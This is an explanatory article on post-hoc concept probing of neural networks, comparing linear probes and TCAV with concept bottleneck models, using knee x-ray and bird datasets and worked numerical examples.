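# Post-hoc concept probing of neural networks: linear probes compared with models trained on concepts

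## Two ways to find concepts inside a network

Concept probing is a family of methods for finding out whether a trained neural network has learned to detect concepts, which are properties that people use to describe its inputs, such as the stripes on a zebra or a bone spur in a knee. For example, a radiologist who is surprised by a network's grade for the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray may want to know whether the network detected a bone spur. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a radiologist in roughly this position who also wants to know whether the grade would change if she told the network that there was a bone spur.

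She can't find out from a network that outputs only the grade. She has two main options. She can leave the network as it is and search its internal numbers for a trace of the bone spur, or she can have someone build a different network that must estimate bone spurs before it gives a grade. Koh and colleagues tried both on the same data, and the second approach predicted the concepts more accurately.

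### What a network computes

To a computer, an x-ray is a grid of brightness values. Koh and colleagues shrank each x-ray to 512 by 512 pixels, so their networks started from about 262,000 numbers. A network turns these numbers into a grade in stages, called layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple rule to the sums (such as setting negative ones to zero) and passes the results on. The numbers that a layer computes for one input are the layer's activations. We can think of them as a vector, or a point in space. A layer with 500 units places every x-ray in a 500-dimensional space, and x-rays that the later layers will treat alike tend to be near each other.

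The weights in those sums come from training. People supply many x-rays, each with a task label, which is the right answer for that image. Here, the task label is a radiologist's severity grade. A training algorithm then gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the task labels. A concept label is a further annotation on the same image, such as whether it shows a bone spur or how far the joint space has narrowed.

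A standard model learns only from inputs and task labels. It may still compute something that tracks bone spurs, because spurs help predict the grade, or it may predict the grade some other way. Even if it does track spurs, no unit is labeled "bone spur", and a combination of many units may represent the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the problem as translating between the network's space of activations and a human space of concepts. The simplest translation to try is a linear one.

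### The probe and the bottleneck

A linear probe is such a translation for a single concept. It takes the activation vector **a** of one layer and computes a score

s = **w** · **a** + b,

with one weight in **w** for each unit of the layer and a constant b. For a yes-or-no concept, a positive score means "present"; for a graded concept, the score is itself the estimate. The researcher fits **w** and b to images with concept labels and leaves the network's own weights frozen. The points where s = 0 form a flat boundary through activation space, with the "spur" images mostly on one side. Kim and colleagues call the direction at right angles to this boundary a concept activation vector, or CAV.

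So the x-ray travels through the standard model and comes out as a grade, exactly as it would have without the probe. Partway through, the researcher copies the activations of one layer and hands them to the probe, which returns an estimate of the concept. Nothing flows back into the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. (The name causes some confusion. The probes of Alain and Bengio predicted the original task labels from each layer, with no concepts involved. "Class probe" is a clearer name for that kind, although many papers call both kinds linear probes.)

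The other approach is the concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues write its prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where x is the input, g maps it to k numbers, one for each concept, and f maps those k numbers to the final label. For the knee x-rays k is 10. The x-ray goes into g, ten concept estimates come out, and f computes the grade from these ten numbers without ever receiving the x-ray. To read off the bone spur, the radiologist looks at its unit. To see what the grade would have been without the spur, she overwrites that unit and runs f again, which is called an intervention.

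Turning an existing design into a bottleneck takes little work. Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it has k units, and add a term to the training objective that penalises each unit for straying from its concept label. They train the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, g learns to predict the concepts and f separately learns to predict the task label from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, g comes first and f then learns from g's estimates, errors included. The joint version trains both at once, minimising

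(task loss) + λ · (sum of the concept losses),

where a loss measures the error of a prediction and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to zero the concept labels stop mattering and the result is a standard model. That makes the standard model a fair control, since it can have the same layers and differ only in what it learned from.

It matters that f has no other input. One could instead train a network with separate outputs for the concepts and the grade, both computed from shared earlier layers. Such a network would also learn from concept labels, but overwriting its estimate of the bone spur wouldn't change the grade, because the grade isn't computed from that estimate.

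### Who needs concept labels, and how many

A probe needs concept labels only after the network has been trained. Anyone with access to the activations can supply them, even for concepts that nobody had in mind during training, and the images need not come from the training data. Sometimes a few images per concept are enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept, collected from an image search engine, to study how a network recognised dumbbells. They found that "arms" mattered most, which agreed with earlier work in which a generated picture of a dumbbell included an arm. Thirty is a small number compared with common datasets for probing language models, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found to contain from hundreds to more than 100,000 examples. They advise running a small pilot first, because the number needed depends on how small a difference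 the researcher wants to detect.

A bottleneck model needs concept labels during training, and Koh and colleagues had them for every training example. Their knee x-ray training data had ten concept values for each of 21,340 observations, more than 200,000 in all. Once trained, the model needs no concept labels because g estimates the concepts.

The cost of labelling concepts depends on who can do it. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, paid online workers to mark features such as eyeglasses and gray hair in photographs of faces, and kept a label only if three workers agreed. They gathered over 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000. Radiologists' time costs much more, but Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra cost may still be modest where a doctor has to look at the image anyway. Concept labels can also reduce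 the number of images needed. One of their knee bottleneck models matched the standard model's task accuracy with about a quarter of the data.

The requirement has also loosened a lot since 2020. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a way to refine a bottleneck guided by a vision-language model (a network trained on images together with text). The method starts with 40 human-annotated samples, then requests more for the concepts with the most uncertain estimates. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses no concept annotations and selects from a pool of candidates that another algorithm has found without supervision. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines a concept bottleneck model by its structure alone, regardless of how its builders obtained the concepts. The models of Koh and colleagues are the stricter kind, with concepts that people named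 and labelled in advance.

### What there is to measure

Comparisons of the two approaches report task accuracy, which is how well a model predicts the final label, and concept accuracy, which is how well it predicts the concept labels, averaged over the concepts. Researchers measure both on images held out from training. A standard model does not predict concept labels, so the concept accuracy reported for it is that of a probe fitted to its activations.

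For graded quantities, the usual measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimates and the true values. For yes-or-no concepts and species names, it is the share of wrong answers. Lower values are better on both measures.

A good concept accuracy tells the radiologist less than she might hope. Her original question, whether the network noticed the bone spur, runs together three questions that can have different answers:

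- Is the concept recoverable from the activations?
- Does the network use it when it computes the grade?
- Can a person change it inside the network and get the grade that should follow?

A probe's accuracy measures how well a concept can be predicted from a network's activations, but the network may base its own predictions on something else. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, attributes this limitation to the probe being trained separately, after the network and without reference to the network's original task.

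*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, splits the first question in two. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on data like the probe's training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the input factors on which the concept depends. The paper's third notion, steerability, covers use and change together, and is tested by editing the activations and checking whether the model's actions shift as they should. There is good evidence that a probe can read a concept even when steering does not have the intended effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, reports a correlation of −0.002 between how confident a probe was about a case and how much steering changed the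 outcome.

In a bottleneck model, the grade depends on the concept units by design because they are the only input to f, and a person can overwrite any of them. But this structure doesn't guarantee that the unit named "bone spur" represents bone spurs. High concept accuracy is some evidence that it does, so the measure matters for both methods.

### The two datasets

Most of the direct evidence comes from two collections of images. The first is knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running observational study. NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page reports 4,796 participants, aged 45 to 79 when they joined. After filtering, Koh and colleagues had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. They split the data by patient, so no one's knees appear in both the training and test sets.

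The task label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists assign on a scale from 0 to 4. According to *Osteoarthritis*, a 2026 medical review, grade 2 means definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing of the joint space, and grade 4 means very large spurs, a severely narrowed or closed joint space, and severe sclerosis, a hardening of the bone under the cartilage. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1, leaving four levels, because most of those x-rays were indistinguishable by their concept labels. The ten concepts cover spurs and sclerosis on the thigh bone and on the shin bone, plus joint space narrowing, each recorded separately for the inner and outer side of the knee. Because these same findings define the grade, the task is very favourable to a bottleneck, and results on it may not carry over to tasks where nobody has written down the relevant concepts. The concept labels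 are instance-level, meaning that each x-ray has its own. Koh and colleagues also rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of 1 on the training set, so always guessing the average would produce a concept RMSE of about 1.

The second collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the task is to name the species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, had online workers annotate every photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour alone accounts for 15. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes and replaced each photograph's labels with class-level labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. An attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a concept error on CUB that looks small may be little better than the roughly 10% error of a predictor that always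 answers "absent".

Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, a large image collection often used to pretrain networks. Koh and colleagues pretrained both their standard and bottleneck bird models on ImageNet, so the overlap is more of a concern for the models' absolute accuracies than for the comparison between them.

### Where the methods came from

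The bottleneck is the older idea. In 2009 three groups published image recognition systems built on describable attributes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used 85 attributes of 50 kinds of animal to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. Kumar and colleagues fed the scores of 65 face attributes into a final classifier that decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted recognition to move from naming objects to describing them, so that a system could at least report "hairy and four-legged" about an animal it could not name. Neural networks that went straight from pixels to labels were soon more accurate than such systems, and many people concluded that using describable concepts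 reduced accuracy. Probing developed as a way to study these more opaque networks. Belinkov traces it to work on word representations in 2015. Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes for image networks in 2016, and Kim and colleagues followed with CAVs in 2017, in a paper published at a conference in 2018. By then a few groups had started putting concept layers into deep networks for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2020. To see whether its benefits justified labelling the concepts, they fitted linear probes to standard models trained on the same images.

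## How a linear probe is trained and checked

Fitting a linear probe is cheap, since the only numbers to find are the weights **w** and the constant b. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier represents stripes. The procedure of Kim and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images for contrast.
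2. Run all of them through the frozen network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Flatten each image's activations into a single vector. A layer of an image network usually computes the same c features at every position on a grid, so a grid of width w and height h gives a vector with w × h × c entries.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of vectors.
5. Test the classifier on images that played no part in the fitting. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set.
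6. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the CAV.

The score **w** · **a** + b is constant along the boundary, so **w** is perpendicular to it. The CAV is therefore **w**, usually rescaled to length 1.

### Finding the weights

Logistic regression is a common choice for step 4. It converts the score into a probability that the image shows the concept,

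p = σ(**w** · **a** + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)),

so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and large positive scores approach 1. The fitting algorithm then looks for the **w** and b that minimise

−(mean of log p over the concept images) − (mean of log(1 − p) over the others) + λ‖**w**‖².

The first two parts are large when the probe gives confident wrong answers. The last part is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The researcher sets its strength with λ, which is unrelated to the λ of the joint bottleneck. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original CAV software defaults to a different linear classifier, the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

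There is also a method that needs no search at all. The researcher averages the activations of the concept images, averages those of the other images, and subtracts:

**w** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋.

The threshold goes halfway between the two groups' average scores, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of probes on a language model. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which the difference-of-means method was about 46 times as fast as logistic regression.

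### An example with two units

In a layer with only two units, for example, two images with the concept might produce the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two images without it (0, 1) and (1, 2). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so their difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. The score is therefore the activation of the first unit. The concept images score 2 and 3 and the others score 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1.5, midway between the two groups' average scores, classifies all four images correctly.

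On the same four points, the direction found by logistic regression without a penalty gradually approaches (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). This direction is perpendicular to the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, which here is the diagonal line where both units are equal. It also classifies all four images correctly. The second unit helps even though it takes the values 1 and 2 in both groups and so carries no information about the concept on its own. The two units rise and fall together within each group, and subtracting the second cancels that shared variation. The choice of direction can change how a new image is classified. An image with activations (2.5, 3) counts as "present" under the difference of means and "absent" under the widest gap.

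Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same divergence in real image networks. To create concepts whose true direction they could measure, they altered images, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or brightening x-rays of hands. They then found the true direction by comparing the network's activations for an image with and without the alteration. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's direction was, but the support vector machine separated the two groups of images better.

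So fitting a classifier is best for concept accuracy, but researchers have reason to prefer the difference of means when they want to use the direction for something else. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the plain difference of means as the concept's direction, but measures accuracy with a version corrected for correlations between units.

### Which layer, which images, how many

Each layer needs its own probe, and accuracy can vary by layer. When Kim and colleagues fitted probes throughout a network, the probes detected colours with high accuracy at every layer, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, rose in the later layers. This fits the usual view that early layers of image networks detect edges and textures and later layers combine them.

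Probe accuracy does not always keep rising with depth. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, probed small image classifiers for two concepts. Accuracy for "snakes" increased with depth, but accuracy for a texture concept, a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, peaked in the middle layers and then fell. They suggest that accuracy for snakes increased because several of the classes the networks were trained to distinguish were kinds of snake. The texture result deserves some caution because its validation set had only 20 images, so a single image changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

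Researchers often try several layers and report the best one. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that this confuses the layer where a network stores a concept with the layer where a probe reads it best, which may only be where the two sets of examples differ most in surface features. Choosing the layer by its test score also inflates that score, so researchers should use separate images to choose it.

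The number of images affects how repeatable the result is. Random images take almost no effort to collect, but people have to pick out the concept images, although Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random images, and they found the same in experiments on images, tables and text. A repeatable CAV can still point in the wrong direction, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images in place of the concept images will produce a CAV.

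A linear probe will usually classify its training images perfectly, whether or not the layer encodes the concept. A layer often has far more units than the researcher has images, and when a space has more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points, however they are labelled. Only accuracy on held-out images therefore has any bearing on the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 concepts to a large image classifier, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on held-out images was 81%.

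When the classes are perfectly separated, doubling all the weights in logistic regression makes every correct answer more confident and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues left out the penalty and kept only the direction of the weights. Adding the penalty λ‖**w**‖² is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. This can help when there are few images, but it also changes the direction of the weights. In the two-unit example, a very strong penalty moves the direction found by logistic regression from (1, −1) back to (1, 0).

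This penalty has little effect on a unit with large activations, because the unit needs only a small weight. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore standardises each unit first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation on the training set. This can change which boundary the fitting finds, but not whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. Pahde and colleagues found that scaling brought their classifiers' directions closer to the true ones, and that people often skip it.

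Random images are not always the best contrast. A probe that separates striped textures from random photographs may respond to textures in general, so Kim and colleagues also fitted relative CAVs, which use images of related concepts as the contrast, such as dots and meshes for stripes. The probe then has to distinguish stripes from other patterns. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a variant that needs no contrast images because it averages the activations of the concept images alone.

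All of this assumes that the concept is present or absent. For a graded concept, such as how far the joint space in a knee has narrowed, the researcher can use ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (tᵢ − **w** · **a**ᵢ − b)² + λ‖**w**‖²,

where tᵢ is the true value for image i.

### Comparing the score with something

An accuracy of 81% is well above chance if half the test images show the concept, as they did for Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. On the bird attributes, the same accuracy would be worse than always answering "absent", which is right about 90% of the time. Always giving the most common answer is called the majority-class baseline, and it becomes harder to beat as the concept becomes rarer. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the baseline's error goes to zero under extreme imbalance. To account for this, researchers can balance the test set or report the baseline beside the result. Even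 a probe that beats the baseline may be responding to something that tends to accompany the concept.

In a second comparison, the researcher fits the same kind of probe to an untrained network of the same design, with its weights left at their random starting values. Random weights scramble the input but keep most of its information, so the probe can often still predict the concept. Only accuracy above what the probe reaches on the untrained network can be credited to training.

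Comparison with an untrained network can overturn a probing result. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) fitted linear probes to a network that designs molecules, using ridge regression for graded properties. The probes predicted polarity, size and other chemical properties well, but probes on an untrained copy of the network scored essentially the same on every property, with a difference within 0.005 for drug-likeness. The good scores were therefore not evidence that the network had learned chemistry. They concluded that the scores came from the way the network receives and combines information about atoms. I would guess that something similar holds for the colours in Kim and colleagues' experiment, since colour is already present in the pixels.

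In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word of a sentence. The probes predicted the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. To check the probes, Hewitt and Liang also created a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. Because the tags are unrelated to how language works, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Memorising also helps on the test sentences, because they mostly contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

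A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, because it could memorise nearly all the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual method of randomly switching off units during training, did not raise selectivity.

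Hewitt and Liang also compared two trained layers of ELMo with an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | Nonlinear probe: accuracy (%) | Nonlinear probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

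Probe accuracy is barely higher on the second trained layer than on the untrained one, and slightly lower with the nonlinear probe, but selectivity is much higher on the second trained layer. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a probe on the untrained layer can easily identify the word and guess the tag from that, while a probe on the second trained layer has to rely more on what training added.

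Selectivity relies on accuracy on the random tags being a property of the probe, but that accuracy also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a model with random weights. It also varies in the table for the same kind of linear probe, where subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% on the random tags.

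The simplest counterpart for images is to shuffle the concept labels among them, as A S and colleagues did with molecules. No image recurs in the test set, so a sound probe should do no better than chance there. For bird photographs with class-level labels, a closer copy of the original control is to give each species a random value for a made-up attribute. A probe could probably predict that attribute from any layer that identifies the species well, so concept accuracies based on class-level labels call for caution.

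### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes how hard the probe had to work. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | **a**ᵢ), the message needs

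−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | **a**ᵢ) bits.

A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit to send, and a label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to send it too. A complicated probe reduces the number of bits needed for the labels but takes many bits to send.

Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and a first portion of t₁ labels, the length is

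t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next portion | probe trained on the earlier portions).

A probe that does well after training on few examples gives a short code. The online version is easier to adopt because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a nonlinear probe. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Judged by accuracy alone, the vectors would appear to represent random tags better than parts of speech. Both codes were shorter for the real tags, as they should be. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code took 173 and 302. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was never shorter for them.

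Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On a different part-of-speech dataset, probes on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, a gap of about two points. The variational code was 209 kilobits long with trained weights and 273 with random ones, about 31% longer.

### Whether a probe should be simple

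Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. They point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, and its success then reflects the probe's own ability to learn.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite rule: use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information,

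I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations R. No probe can have a lower expected log loss than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. They also object to selectivity as a criterion, since the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table and maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Memorising, they add, is part of how people learn words.

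They accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about the network, provided that no two inputs produce the same activations. A network computes its activations from the input, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the input does, and under that condition they contain exactly as much. In experiments on eleven languages, they compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. Their estimates showed more part-of-speech information in BERT for only five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT had more information in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Some of the part-of-speech differences were negative, which is impossible in theory, and they attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes to limited data. They recommend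 that future work define and measure how easy information is to extract.

Ease of extraction matters for the radiologist's question because the pixels of a knee x-ray already contain the bone spur she can see. A probe powerful enough to find the spur in the pixels would be a new spur detector, and she would learn nothing from its success about the network that graded the knee. A linear probe can compute only one weighted sum of the activations. Each unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so a high score shows that the concept is in a form the rest of the network could readily use. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may encode the concept in a form that no single weighted sum can recover.

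## Testing whether a prediction depends on the concept

Even if a linear probe detects bone spurs accurately in a network that grades knee x-rays, the grade may depend on something else.

### Readable but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks on a task where a particular concept was no help, then probed the networks for that concept. Each network received two sentences and had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They selected 69,652 pairs from a large collection, all with both main verbs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, a network could not improve its answers by telling past from present. For comparison, they trained the same network designs on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

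The probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. For one model design, they identified the tense of new sentences with 82.9% accuracy when the model had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone, where guessing would score 50%. The results were similar when the probes identified whether a sentence's subject or object was singular. The probes had a hidden layer, which made them more flexible than linear probes, but they could not simply have memorised the answers, because the test sentences used different key words from the training sentences.

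Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense in their simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The bird models of Koh and colleagues, which started from ImageNet training, may be similar. A probe could find a feature in them that the network learned for ImageNet and never needed for naming birds.

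Pretraining doesn't explain everything. Ravichander and colleagues also made up a task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which did the task just as well, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason.

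A probe can therefore be accurate whether or not the network uses the concept. Ravichander and colleagues think negative evidence can be more informative, because a network that still does its task after someone suppresses the concept in its activations doesn't need the concept. Evidence that a network does use the concept has to come from the part that turns activations into a prediction, and probing doesn't examine that part.

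### The derivative along a concept

Kim and colleagues examined that part of the network with a method called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. It measures how the score for a class responds when the activations move slightly in the direction of a concept. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, the researcher takes the CAV for stripes, **v**, scaled to length 1, and does the following:

1. Run a zebra photograph through the network and record its activations **a** at the layer where the CAV was fitted.
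2. Treat the remaining layers as a function h, which turns **a** into the network's score for "zebra". This is the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
3. Calculate the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score changes as **a** moves along **v**:

   S = lim [h(**a** + ε**v**) − h(**a**)] / ε = ∇h(**a**) · **v**, as ε goes to 0.

The gradient ∇h(**a**) lists how quickly the score changes with each unit. Software for training networks computes gradients routinely.
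4. Repeat this for all the zebra photographs. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S is positive.

A score near 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra image, and a score near 0 means that the step lowers it for almost every one. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. For a network that outputs a single severity grade, the same calculation works with the grade in place of the class score.

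If a layer has two units, z₁ and z₂, and the class score is their product, z₁z₂, the gradient of the score is (z₂, z₁). If the CAV is (1, 0), the derivative in its direction is z₂, which is positive for three of the four inputs below, so the TCAV score is 0.75. For the input (1, −1), a small increase in z₁ lowers the class score because z₂ is negative.

| Activations (z₁, z₂) | Derivative along (1, 0) | Derivative along (1, −1), before rescaling |
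|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

The last column shows the result for a different CAV. In the two-unit example of the previous section, the difference of means was (1, 0) and logistic regression approached (1, −1). Both separated the concept images from the others perfectly, but here they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept favours the class. Pahde and colleagues, who found the difference of means closer to the true direction, report that it also gave better TCAV results in controlled experiments.

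The TCAV score ignores the size of the derivatives, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 3, although Kim and colleagues mention that the sizes could be used as well. Ignoring size matters most when the remaining layers are linear, as they are just before the output of many networks. The gradient is then the same for every input, so almost any direction, even a random one, scores exactly 0 or 1. The derivative also describes only the effect of a very small step, and larger changes to the activations may have different effects.

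To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √500).

The test also uses half the usual significance threshold, to correct for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of an image classifier, dots had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the result failed this test. Whenever the CAVs passed, stripes ranked as the most important texture.

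Passing the test shows that a score is repeatable, but the effect can still be small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 500 runs are enough for an average of 0.53 to pass easily.

TCAV confirmed some obvious associations in two widely used image classifiers, such as red with fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network was trained with gender labels.

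### Tests with a known answer

It's hard to check a result like the one for aprons because nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they could find out, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. In one version the caption always named the right object, and in others each caption had a set chance, called the noise level, of being replaced with a random word (30%, for example). They trained four networks at different noise levels.

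Each network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. To see which it had done, Kim and colleagues tested it on photographs without captions, where only a network that recognised the object would remain accurate. They then fitted one CAV to the objects and another to the captions. For the caption CAV, they used images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

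All the networks relied mainly on the object to recognize cabs, however reliable the captions were, and the TCAV score for the object was high. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on images without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two cues, although a caption and a cucumber are much easier to separate than a bone spur and a narrowed joint space.

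Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, a popular alternative. A saliency map highlights the pixels to which the class score is most sensitive. It also relies on derivatives, but takes them with respect to pixels. Fifty online workers looked at photographs and their saliency maps, and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They saw two kinds of saliency map, for networks trained with fully reliable or fully random captions. The workers correctly identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The workers did not see TCAV scores, so the study does not measure how well people interpret those.

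The medical test had no known correct answers to check the scores against. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4. For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, a group of aneurysm findings had a relatively high score, even though doctors associate them with a more severe level.

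This disagreement matched the network's frequent error of grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give those findings less weight at level 1. TCAV had suggested a plausible cause for the error, but it gave her no way to make the correction, and they did not test whether the correction would have helped.

### Why more images may not settle the score

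Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same analysis can produce a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. A CAV becomes more repeatable as the number of random images grows, as the previous section described, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off.

The cause is the images whose derivative is close to zero. Suppose the true derivative for one image is μ and the estimate varies around it with a standard error τ, which shrinks as the researcher adds images. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the image counts as positive is Φ(μ/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As τ shrinks, this chance approaches 1 if μ is above zero but stays at one half if μ is exactly zero. These random signs don't average out across the class either, because all the images share one CAV and their signs may change together.

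Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images into many modest batches, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the TCAV scores. The variance of this average falls roughly in proportion to 1/s, where s is the number of batches. However, *α-TCAV* argues that smaller batches produce noisier CAVs, which pull the average towards 0.5. For example, if an image's derivative would be two standard errors above zero with all the data in one CAV, its expected contribution to the score is 0.98 with that CAV, but 0.81 with the data split into five batches.

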